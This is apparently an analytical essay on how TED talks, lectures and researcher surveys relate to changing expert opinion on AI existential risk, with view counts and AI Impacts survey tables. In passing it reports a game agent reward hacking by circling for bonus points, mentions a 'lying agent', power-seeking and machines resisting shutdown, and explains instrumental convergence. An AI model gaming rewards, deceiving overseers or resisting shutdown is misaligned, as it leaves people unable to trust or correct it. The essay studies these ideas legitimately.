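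A steady risk of 10 per cent a year comes to 27 per cent over three years, while a coin flip over three years requires about 21 per cent a year. The two forecasts are compatible because the coin flip assumes the fastest possible development and Christiano thinks much of the risk lies after the first year. News coverage can easily drop these assumptions. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reported that a coin toss might be the best odds we get over "the next year or so", which shortens the period and presents Christiano's worst case as his best. Wilkins also found it odd that someone with these views should sit on OpenAI's board, but that objection does not address Christiano's reasons for holding them.

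### Certainty and remedies compared

| Speaker | Connection with building AI | How certain | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2018 and 2023 | Physicist who moved into machine learning | Disaster probable if people are unprepared | Plan ahead; build tools with proofs of safety |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | None at a leading laboratory | Expects everyone to die | International ban on large training runs |
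| Hinton, 2023 | Pioneer of deep learning, formerly at Google | Very unsure; 20 per cent within 20 years (in 2025) | No clear remedy; more safety research |
| Sutskever, 2023 | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Concerned but hopeful | Technical research; cooperation between rivals |
| Bengio, 2025 | Pioneer of deep learning | Even 1 per cent is too much | AI without goals of its own, among other approaches |
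| Christiano, 2026 | Developed a standard training method; OpenAI Foundation board | About 10 per cent within a year; even odds within three if development is fastest | Slow down now; secure the laboratories |

The probabilities are estimates, and they don't all refer to the same event. Hinton's 20 per cent over twenty years, spread evenly, is about 1 per cent a year, roughly a tenth of Christiano's figure for the coming year. The two men spoke sixteen months apart, and AI advanced a great deal in between. Hinton now says superintelligence is closer than he ever believed.

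None of the people who built the technology has been as certain of disaster as Yudkowsky, but their remedies have moved somewhat closer to his. In 2023 OpenAI's chief scientist expected competitors to start cooperating voluntarily. According to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Christiano wrote when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Two months later he was asking it to stop training bigger models.

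## Viewing figures and researchers' accounts of what changed their minds

The best-qualified speakers did not draw the largest audiences. Harris had never worked in AI, yet people have played his TED talk several times as often as Russell's. Viewing figures don't show whether machine learning researchers were watching, so evidence about researchers has to come mainly from their own accounts of what changed their minds. The best-known researchers who changed their minds do not credit a talk.

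### How many people watched

| Speaker | Platform | Count | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris (2016 talk) | TED website | 6,197,515 | May 2024 |
| Harris (2016 talk) | YouTube | 3.7 million | Undated |
| Bostrom (2015 talk) | TED website | 4,632,705 | Undated, probably before 2024 |
| Bostrom (2015 talk) | YouTube | 2.7 million | Undated |
| Tegmark (2018 talk) | TED website | 1,663,696 | June 2026 |
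| Russell (2017 talk) | TED website | 1,465,832 | Undated, probably before 2024 |

The TED figures for Bostrom and Russell come from a website that copies TED's pages and adds translations. The same site lists 5,024,015 views for Harris, over a million fewer than TED's own page showed in May 2024, so its counts are probably old. If it copied the three pages at about the same time, Harris's talk had only 8 per cent more views than Bostrom's but more than three times as many as Russell's. Harris already had a popular podcast, which may explain much of his lead.

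Adding the TED and YouTube figures together would be unwise because it might count some views twice. Tubefilter's *TED Talks Gets 500 Million Views in 5 Years* (2011) reports a total for TED across all its outlets, of which YouTube supplied only 14 per cent. The figures on TED's own pages may also include views from other outlets.

A view also requires much less than watching a video to the end. Until August 2026, YouTube counted a view when somebody clicked on a video or let it run past the first few seconds. Since 24 August, it has counted one from the first frame, even when the video starts automatically because somebody's cursor passed over it (YouTube, 2026), so later totals are not comparable with earlier ones. According to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*, YouTube discards some repeats, such as one person playing a video in several tabs, but showing a video as an advertisement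 can add to its public count. A student who watches a Bostrom talk in three different weeks may well add three views, and a lecture hall watching it on one screen adds one.

Even a perfect view count would be poor evidence about machine learning researchers, because there are too few of them to affect it much. If the field had 20,000 active researchers and each watched Harris's talk once, they would account for 0.3 per cent of its 6.2 million views, and the total would still round to 6.2 million without them.

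*Scholarly use of social media and altmetrics* (2016), a literature review, cites a survey in which most UK scholars used video for scholarly communication, though only 20 per cent had ever made one. But a researcher who watches conference presentations may never have watched Harris's talk. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that only 39 per cent of the nearly 100 AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 had heard of AI alignment. By then, the four talks in the table had been online for four to seven years. Some of the other 61 per cent may have known the argument without the name, since Bostrom called it the control problem.

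### What a TED talk does for a scientist

*Scientists Popularizing Science* (Sugimoto, Thelwall and colleagues, 2013) studied the 1,202 talks that were on both TED's website and YouTube in April 2012. Only 21 per cent of the 998 individual speakers were academics, defined as people with a doctorate and a post at an academic institution. Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark would meet that definition, but Harris and Yudkowsky would not. Most of the academics were senior, and they were already cited more than the average for their fields. MIT, Oxford and Berkeley, where Tegmark, Bostrom and Russell respectively worked, were among the ten institutions with the most speakers.

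The median talk by an academic had 439,112 views on TED's website, compared with 390,473 for other speakers, a gap small enough to be chance. Viewers responded more to academics, whose median talk had about 268 comments on YouTube, against 189 for other speakers, and a slightly higher share of likes. People may take a talk more seriously when the speaker has a university post, or academics may choose subjects that people like to argue about. *Computational Analysis of Speech Clarity Predicts Audience Engagement in TED Talks* (2026) also links clear speech to a more engaged audience.

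Judging by the comments, the audience seems to vary by website. For *A Community of Curious Souls* (Tsou, Thelwall and colleagues, 2014), coders classified 595 comments on science and technology talks without knowing where each was posted. Commenters on YouTube were more likely to discuss the speaker, and those on TED's website the content. In a wider sample that included other subjects, commenters were more emotional, both favourably and unfavourably, when the speaker was a woman. Reactions to the speaker are therefore part of how people receive a talk, but few viewers comment, and those who do may not be typical.

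Sugimoto and colleagues found that giving a TED talk had no apparent effect on how often other academics cited the speaker afterwards. They concluded that TED popularises research but may not promote a scientist's work among peers.

The study could easily have missed a modest effect. Citations build up slowly, and the study could follow an online talk for at most about five years, because TED began putting talks online in 2006 and the publication data ended in 2011. TED's curators may also invite people at the height of their success. Citations to their work would tend to fall afterwards, which could hide a small gain from the talk.

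Citations are a poor measure of whether colleagues share a speaker's worries. A researcher might cite Russell's work on probability but think he is wrong about superintelligence. Another might come to agree with his TED talk but never have a reason to cite him.

### Hinton's and Bengio's accounts

A personal account of a changed mind is much like a case report in medicine, which describes what happened to a single patient. Either can show that something is possible, but not how common it is. People can also be wrong about what changed their minds, just as patients can be wrong about what cured them.

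In May 2023, Hinton told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but that he no longer thought so. His recollection is consistent with his 2015 forecast of 2070 at the earliest, which was 55 years away at the time.

Hinton has attributed his change of mind mostly to what he saw while working at Google. The company's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long regarded as a test of real understanding. He had also been trying to design computers that learn more as brains do, and he came to believe that digital systems have the advantage because their copies can share what they learn.

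Hinton does not credit a talk with changing his mind, although Bostrom had discussed the danger with him in person. According to Khatchadourian, when Bostrom asked Hinton why he continued his research, he answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Hinton knew the argument and already doubted that people could control such machines, but he thought the danger was distant. No lecture in 2015 could have shown him a machine that explained jokes. Harris had told his audience that it did not matter when such machines arrived, but the timing seems to have mattered most to Hinton.

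Bengio's account is similar. He has said that his turning point came in the months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when he realised how far AI had advanced and began to fear for his grandson's future. He too already knew the argument. In 2019 he praised Russell's book *Human Compatible* as essential reading. That autumn, in a public discussion on Facebook, Russell put a version of the coffee-robot argument to LeCun, and Bengio asked LeCun how he would answer it. Bengio did not make safety the centre of his research until 2023. He has since said that he should have seen the danger earlier, and that researchers find it hard to accept that their work could be harmful.

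By these accounts, new AI systems persuaded both men where arguments had not. But arguments may have affected how they interpreted those systems. LeCun knew the same models and had argued with Russell directly, yet he remained unworried. If Bengio had never read Russell, he might have seen ChatGPT only as a triumph for the field he had helped to found. The accounts may understate this influence, because people tend to remember the event that finally changed their mind better than the reading that prepared them for it.

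### How other people came to the subject

Some people who took up AI risk early have credited essays with drawing them to it. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who now funds safety research, read Yudkowsky's writing in 2009 and arranged to meet him. Nate Soares, a Google engineer who went on to run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also came to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays. The essays total hundreds of thousands of words, far more than any talk, and Yudkowsky's lack of a degree did not put off either man. But both took up the subject before Bostrom's 2015 talk, so the TED talks on AI risk could not have prompted their interest.

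Surveys asking people in the field how they first heard of the problem could give better evidence. Most of the questions in *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* concern what people needed next. In early 2021 AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, asked what information they lacked, what would help them and why they were not already working on safety. In a survey for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, 61 people were asked about their plans, and most intended to look for a job, internship or fellowship. Neither survey produced a count of how many people came through talks, books, blogs, courses or friends. A commenter on the analysis mentions a 70-person survey with a question that amounted to "what converted you", but its organisers offered to share the results only privately.

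The organiser of AI Safety Support's survey estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI safety. This is the closest thing to a figure for video. If the estimate is right, video can reach people who are willing to consider working on the problem. But it is weak evidence that lectures by famous scientists do the same, because Miles is known mainly for his videos and viewers can follow his channel for years.

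The organiser based the estimate on when the responses arrived, so it shows how people found the survey, not necessarily how they found the subject. Someone could have read Bostrom's book first and then found Miles's channel while looking for videos. The course survey had the opposite bias because its organisers announced it on LessWrong, the website that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. Any comparison of videos with essays based on these surveys would largely reflect where the organisers advertised.

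Getting people interested is also only part of the task. The same organiser recalled that a substantial fraction of applicants wanted help that already existed but that they had not heard of. The organiser could not remember the exact percentage and put it between 20 and 70. A researcher who left Harris's talk worried still had to find a problem to work on and someone to fund the work.

### Why an account might leave out a talk

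People's accounts of what changed their minds probably understate the influence of the talks. The release of ChatGPT was a famous event that people can easily place in their own lives, but few will remember which week in 2016 they watched a video, or whether they were already worried about AI beforehand.

Survivorship bias can make the talks look more influential than they were. People who join a field sometimes write about how they got there, while those who watched Sam Harris's TED talk and didn't change careers have little reason to write about it. Suppose ten alignment researchers said that a TED talk had changed their careers. That would be a remarkable success if a hundred researchers had watched it but a very small one if ten thousand had, and readers couldn't tell which from the ten accounts alone.

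Progress in AI could also explain nearly every change of mind in these years. A researcher who watched Russell in 2017 and was worried by 2020 had meanwhile seen programs learn Go from scratch and write passable prose. We could separate the two causes only by comparing that researcher with similar people who saw the same advances but not the talk. Even an honest personal account can't provide that comparison.

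Hinton and Bengio are also only two people. If half of all the researchers who changed their minds did so because of a talk, and all of those said so, two researchers picked at random would both leave talks out a quarter of the time (0.5²). Smaller effects are much harder to rule out. If talks had changed the minds of only one in ten of them, it would take about 28 accounts to reduce the chance that none mentioned a talk to 5 per cent (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05).

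Hinton had discussed the danger with Bostrom, and Bengio had read and praised Russell's book, yet both carried on much as before for years. Their accounts suggest that a good argument from a well-known advocate was not enough by itself to change their minds.

But Hinton and Bengio are unusual, because they could discuss AI risk directly with the people who gave the talks. A doctoral student at a university where nobody worked on alignment could not, and might have first heard of the problem in a video. Students can also influence senior researchers. David Krueger, for example, was working on alignment as a doctoral student at Bengio's institute in Montreal several years before Bengio turned to it. If a talk persuades a student, who then persuades a supervisor, the supervisor will probably credit the student and may never hear of the talk.

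## Surveys of machine learning researchers

Surveys of several thousand researchers give a rough picture of how opinion in the field changed, which a few personal accounts can't. Researchers took Russell's argument considerably more seriously in 2022 than in 2016, but most still did not think the problem it describes was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent.

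### Two polls and two headlines

In his TED talk, Bostrom cited a poll of AI experts that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller conducted in 2012 and 2013. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. Müller and Bostrom counted a machine as human-level if it could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

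In a September 2016 article headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", Oren Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main data on timing came from opinion surveys. He responded with his own survey, asking fellows of the AAAI, the main professional association for AI, when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows replied, 41 per cent of those he asked. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never.

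The two polls hardly conflict. Twenty-five years from 2016 is 2041, and Bostrom's experts expected even human-level AI at about that date or later, with superintelligence probably following within another thirty years. A fellow who agreed with every number in Bostrom's poll would have chosen "more than 25 years", the same answer as a colleague who expected superintelligence in 2500. Etzioni's question also forced people to pick one period, so someone who saw a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2041 could not report it.

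Etzioni's headline was about a threat, but he had asked the fellows only when they expected superintelligence. A fellow could expect it in 2060 and still fear it. Only the 20 fellows who answered "never" really disagreed with Bostrom, and they were outnumbered three to one.

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Bostrom's book was influential because of its explanation of the danger, which Etzioni had not addressed. This was a good reply, but it did not show what other researchers thought of that explanation, since neither poll had asked experts to judge the argument. Dafoe and several colleagues had put that question to researchers a few months earlier.

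### How researchers rated Russell's argument

The research group AI Impacts runs a series of surveys called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, a May and June 2016 survey of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. AI Impacts repeated most of the questions in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023.

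In each round, some respondents read a passage that began "Stuart Russell summarizes an argument for why highly advanced AI might pose a risk" and then quoted his 2014 piece on what happens when an objective leaves out something people care about. They rated how important the problem is, how valuable it is to work on it today, and how difficult it is. The figures for the two later rounds come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

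| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| | No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| | Yes, moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| | Yes, very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| | Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less valuable | 22% | 10% | 8% |
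| | Less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| | As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| | More valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| | Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% | 9% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| | Easier | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| | As hard | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| | Harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| | Much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |

The share who called the problem very important or among the most important rose from 39 per cent in 2016 to 58 per cent in 2022, and was 54 per cent in 2023. The share who thought it harder than other problems rose from 33 to 57 per cent and stayed there.

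The rise therefore came before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a few months after the 2022 round. The following year, Yudkowsky and Hinton gave their lectures and two open letters about AI risk were widely publicised. Yet the share who put the problem among the most important in the field fell from 21 to 13 per cent. The 2022 figures are less precise because far fewer people took part. A separate question on safety research had 263 responses that year. If about as many people rated Russell's argument, the four-point fall in the combined share could easily be chance, but the eight-point fall in the top category probably isn't. Either way, there is no sign that concern surged in response to the most famous warnings.

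The ratings of value are the survey's closest test of Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 most respondents seemed to agree with him. About 63 per cent thought Russell's problem less valuable to work on than other problems, including many who considered it important. That share fell to 40 per cent in 2022 and 30 per cent in 2023, though only 31 per cent in 2023 thought it more valuable than other problems. Respondents who rated it as valuable as other problems were hardly dismissing it, because researchers spend most of their careers on problems they consider no more valuable than many others.

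The 2016 survey results could support opposite headlines. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that researchers broadly supported the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. She noted that two thirds considered Russell's problem at least moderately important and that a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. Etzioni could have reported, just as accurately, that nearly two thirds thought it less valuable to work on than other problems.

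AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 but does not seem to have published the results. Its *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, described them as "coming soon" and still did so in June 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) gave one of the survey's questions to 241 language models and used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

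The most recent published ratings are therefore three years old, and some of the expectations behind them have proved inaccurate. The 2023 respondents thought AI would write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. The progress in mathematics that Christiano described in Toronto came far sooner than they expected.

### Estimates of the chance of disaster

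In its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median probability for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5 per cent in all three surveys. The average rose from 9 per cent in 2016 to 14 per cent in 2022, then fell back to 9 per cent in 2023.

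Support for Russell's argument rose, but the typical forecast of catastrophe did not. The survey does not show why. Respondents might have come to think both that the problem was more serious and that researchers were more likely to solve it, or they might have used 5 per cent as a round number meaning "unlikely but possible".

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the two later rounds added more direct questions about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median estimate was 5 per cent that AI would cause this in any way, but 10 per cent that it would happen because people could not control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Separate random groups answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the same pattern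 had appeared in 2022. Mentioning a specific way for something to go wrong often makes it seem more probable. Speakers' vivid stories about machines that resist being switched off may have the same effect.

Many respondents were both optimistic and worried. In 2023, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one. The same person could easily hold both views, which helps to reconcile two other surveys that Grace and colleagues describe. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 72 per cent were optimistic about where AI would end up. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, 36 per cent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

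In 2019, between AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, about 20 per cent of those they invited. They published the results on ethics and governance in 2021. The researchers' median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent, but about two thirds wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. In AI Impacts' surveys the corresponding share was 49 per cent in 2016, 69 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. Most of the increase had apparently occurred by 2019, although Zhang's team reworded many questions, so small differences between the surveys are meaningless.

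Wanting more safety research is also a weak sign of agreement with Russell or Bostrom, because someone who considered superintelligence a fantasy could still want much more of it. AI Impacts defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, such as making algorithms easier to interpret. In 2023, half the respondents also saw work on bias listed as an example, which made no detectable difference to their answers.

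Respondents in 2023 seemed to accept the Midas problem in Russell's passage more readily than instrumental convergence. About 82 per cent thought it likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of eleven traits to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. The high ratings for the passage as a whole may therefore overstate support for instrumental convergence.

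### Misunderstood by the public

AI Impacts also asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 118 respondents who answered in 2016, 74 described the misunderstandings they thought most important. AI Impacts sorted these into categories, some of which overlap. The largest group, 13 people, said that the public underestimates how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress. Eleven objected to the belief that AI will control us or come into conflict with us, and ten thought that people overestimate what current systems can do. Seven blamed fiction, and six mentioned the idea that AI will be human-like or sentient. Only two thought that people overestimate the distance to strong AI.

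In 2022, 59 per cent of respondents said that people's concerns were due to misunderstandings almost entirely or to a large extent, as did 55 per cent in 2023. This seems odd, because 58 per cent in 2022 and 54 per cent in 2023 rated Russell's problem very important or higher. Different random groups answered the two questions, but if both groups were typical, at least 9 per cent of the 2023 respondents must have held both views (54 + 55 - 100).

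A person can hold both views without contradiction. "People's concerns" can include killer robots and conscious machines, and Russell begins his passage by dismissing "spooky emergent consciousness". Many of the 2016 complaints were about whether general AI is close, and his argument doesn't depend on that. The views of the eleven people who objected to talk of control or conflict are harder to reconcile with Russell's, because he expects a capable machine with the wrong objective to come into conflict with us.

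These answers suggest that many researchers distinguished a technical version of the worry from the popular one. This would help a speaker like Russell, who could present the technical version as a colleague, but would put Harris at a disadvantage, because researchers might have seen him as one of those who misunderstood their work.

### How well researchers know the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics, what they already knew, which can't be learned from their ratings of a passage they have just read. Of these experts, 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence.

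Ten people, about 9 per cent of the sample, worked on AI safety. If all ten knew the term, as seems likely, only about 13 of the other 101 did. By contrast, 47 per cent of the whole sample said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. The safety researchers were less familiar than the others with some standard machine learning ideas, such as Markov random fields.

Field tested whether respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence", so this poor result may understate how many had absorbed the idea from a decade of lectures in which it was central. Someone who remembered Russell's line about fetching the coffee could still have said they had never heard of instrumental convergence. A better test of the talks would describe the coffee robot and ask whether the example was familiar.

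Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with safety concepts. Explaining the concepts, as talks on AI risk do, may make researchers worry. Researchers who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject, and those who have read about it and found it unconvincing may not bother to learn its terms. A survey taken at a single moment can't separate these explanations. With 111 respondents, the figure of 21 per cent could also be off by about eight points either way.

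### People who did not reply

AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 21, 17 and 15 per cent of those invited responded, respectively. If researchers who worry about AI are more likely to respond, the results will overstate how worried the field is.

The possible error is large. Suppose that researchers who consider Russell's problem very important are twice as likely to reply as those who don't. If they make up a share *p* of the field, their share of the replies is

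2*p* / (2*p* + 1 - *p*) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

This equals the 54 per cent observed in 2023 if *p* is about 37 per cent, in which case the majority among respondents would be a minority in the field. The same correction reduces the 2016 figure from 39 to 24 per cent and the 2022 figure from 58 to 41 per cent. A constant bias would therefore lower each figure considerably but leave most of the rise between 2016 and 2022. Bias could account for the whole rise only if it had grown over that period.

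AI Impacts gives several reasons for thinking that the real bias is much smaller. The 2023 invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress and offered each participant $50, which attracted people with no special interest in risk. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or something similar. This strongly supports the 5 per cent figure but bears less directly on the ratings of Russell's argument, which AI Impacts has not broken down in the same way.

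The survey misses some of the people whose opinions matter most here. In 2023, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average person invited, and people in industry were also under-represented. Answers varied little with seniority, except that researchers with at least 20 years in their field were somewhat less worried. Among them, 48 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents.

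Staff at the leading laboratories may differ more from the rest of the field. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from laboratories and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the laboratory researchers were. Interviews with 25 hand-picked people cannot replace the missing 2024 survey, but their answers suggest that a sample made up mostly of academics may understate concern inside the companies.

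### The effect of wording

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers more than years of events do. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Machines should reach both milestones at about the same time, or the one for occupations a little sooner. In 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching the milestone for tasks by 2047 and the one for occupations by 2116.

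Answers also differed between people asked to name a year for a given probability and people asked to give a probability for a given year. On the question about tasks, the first group put even odds 17 years away and the second group put them 34 years away. Forecasts this sensitive to wording can't be very accurate, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge this.

Comparisons between rounds are safer, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical, so any bias from the wording should be about the same each time. This matters for the questions about Russell's argument, which probably do bias people towards agreement. Three of the five possible answers on importance begin with "yes", and respondents read Russell's case immediately before judging it, with no reply from Ng or anyone else. The rise since 2016 is therefore better evidence than the 54 per cent itself.

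### Why the rise cannot be credited to the talks

AI Impacts surveyed different people in each round, and the field was growing very fast. The survey went to 1,634 authors from the two conferences in 2016 and to about 4,300 in 2022, half of those who had published there in 2021. So at most about a fifth of the 2021 authors could have been invited in 2016.

The average could therefore have risen without anyone changing their mind. The overall figure would reach 58 per cent if 63 per cent of the newcomers rated the problem very important or higher and the remaining fifth did so at the 2016 rate of 39 per cent. Talks might have helped to shape the newcomers' views, since many of them were students when Bostrom, Harris and Russell spoke at TED, but that would be different from persuading the sceptics of 2015. Only repeated answers from the same people could distinguish the two. In 2022 AI Impacts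 contacted researchers who had taken part in earlier surveys, but its published comparisons between rounds use the full samples.

The change between 2015, when the first of the TED talks went online, and 2022 also coincided with enormous progress in AI. A simple explanation is that progress made powerful AI seem closer and that this made Russell's argument seem more urgent, as Hinton's account of his own change of mind would suggest. The survey figures do not fit this very well:

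| Round | Even odds that machines can do every task | Russell's problem very important or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 39% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 58% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 54% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the ratings rose sharply while the expected date moved by only one year. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date became 13 years earlier, but the ratings of importance did not rise. The ratings of value did rise, which makes sense if a closer date mainly affects how soon people think work should start. So shorter forecasts probably weren't the main reason researchers came to see the problem as important.

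So arguments could have made some difference, but lectures were only a small part of what happened in those six years. Researchers built language models that wrote fluent falsehoods and game-playing agents that found absurd ways to score points. Russell published a book, and alignment research began to appear regularly at the conferences where AI Impacts found its respondents. A researcher could have learned from any of these that systems can pursue the wrong objective. AI Impacts' published results do not show whether respondents had watched a talk, so they cannot be used to compare viewers with everyone else.

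The effect of Russell's reputation is just as hard to isolate, because his name came at the start of the passage in every round. Many respondents had presumably learned AI from his textbook, and some may have given the argument more credit for that reason. AI Impacts also asked about an argument without a famous name attached, introducing the idea of an intelligence explosion with the words "some people have argued". The share who found it likely to be broadly correct was 29 per cent in 2016, 33 per cent in 2022 and 29 per cent in 2023, while Russell's argument gained a great deal of support. But the two arguments make quite different claims, and researchers had plenty of reasons unrelated to Russell's name to prefer his.

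AI Impacts could easily run a proper test by showing half of its respondents the same passage introduced by "some people have argued", since it already gives randomly chosen groups different versions of many questions. With the 1,322 people who rated the argument's importance in 2023, this test would probably have detected an effect of eight points or more.

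## Interviews with machine learning researchers and ratings of introductory material

Large opinion surveys have asked machine learning researchers to judge one paragraph by Stuart Russell. A few smaller studies have given them whole essays and recorded lectures, or had them debate an interviewer. The results suggest that researchers respond best to technical material that starts from systems they know. Researchers also say they want to hear from other AI researchers, but nobody has measured how much a speaker's name matters, because no study has put different names on the same text.

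### Eight introductions to AI safety

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) describes a pilot study in which about 28 researchers worked through eight introductions to AI safety. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and Collin Burns picked authors at random from three leading machine learning conferences of 2021. The same people rated all eight items and were told to take them in the same order. The suggested times total three and a half hours.

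Five of the eight introductions came from AI researchers: Russell, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, Sam Bowman of New York University and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. The others came from Gates and from two people at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk, and Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher. Respondents rated each item from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table lists the items from best to worst overall and gives their rough order on each scale.

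| Author | AI researcher? | Form | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | Yes | Blog posts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | No | Lecture | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Bowman | Yes | Essay | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| Schulman | Yes | Essay | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Russell | Yes | Short essay | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Christiano | Yes | Lecture | 6= | Not placed | 4= |
| Cotra | No | Essay | 6= | 6= | 4= |
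| Carlsmith | No | Lecture | 8 | 6= | 8 |

The top two average ratings for liking were close, at 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates, each with a standard error of 0.2. A reader of the study calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance 29 per cent of the time if researchers in general liked the two equally. That calculation treats the ratings as coming from two separate groups, though, and comparing each person's two ratings might be more precise.

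Russell's item was *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a 2014 essay that AI Impacts quotes in its surveys. Respondents agreed with it about as much as with Gates's lecture but learned less from it. That isn't surprising, because the essay was very short and eight years old, and a researcher who already accepted that an objective can leave out something important would have found little new in it.

Gates and Burns also collected written comments. Respondents often said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and that they disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on extinction or fear. Bostrom's TED talk would probably have irritated many of them, because he is a philosopher and used deliberately cartoonish examples.

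However, the respondents' favourite item is partly a defence of philosophy. Steinhardt contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments about very advanced systems. He argues that machine learning researchers underrate the philosophical approach. Respondents may have objected more to arguments that rely only on thought experiments than to thought experiments themselves.

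### The closest test of a talk

Nobody seems to have asked a random sample of machine learning researchers to rate one of the TED talks. The nearest substitute is Gates's lecture, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (2022). Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) said it would present results from over 70 interviews with AI researchers. Gates spent the first 23 minutes on the case that AI could cause human extinction, and the next 25 on what the researchers had said.

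Much of Gates's case came from the talks discussed earlier. Gates quoted Bostrom on instrumental convergence and Russell on fetching the coffee, and compared people to ants that are in the way, as Harris had. But Gates began with recent progress in language and image models, then cited the estimates of the chance of disaster that machine learning researchers had given AI Impacts in 2016. The main example of a wrong objective was a real program that was rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, although its designers wanted it to win the race. It found a corner of the course where bonus items kept reappearing, and circled there collecting them instead of racing.

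The second half probably helped too. Viewers who thought that engineers would simply test such systems heard that other researchers had raised the same objection, and then heard Gates's reply. None of the TED speakers had time to answer objections this way. Gates also admitted that no existing system was trying to avoid being switched off. Lecturers now have better material, such as the lying agent that Christiano described in Toronto.

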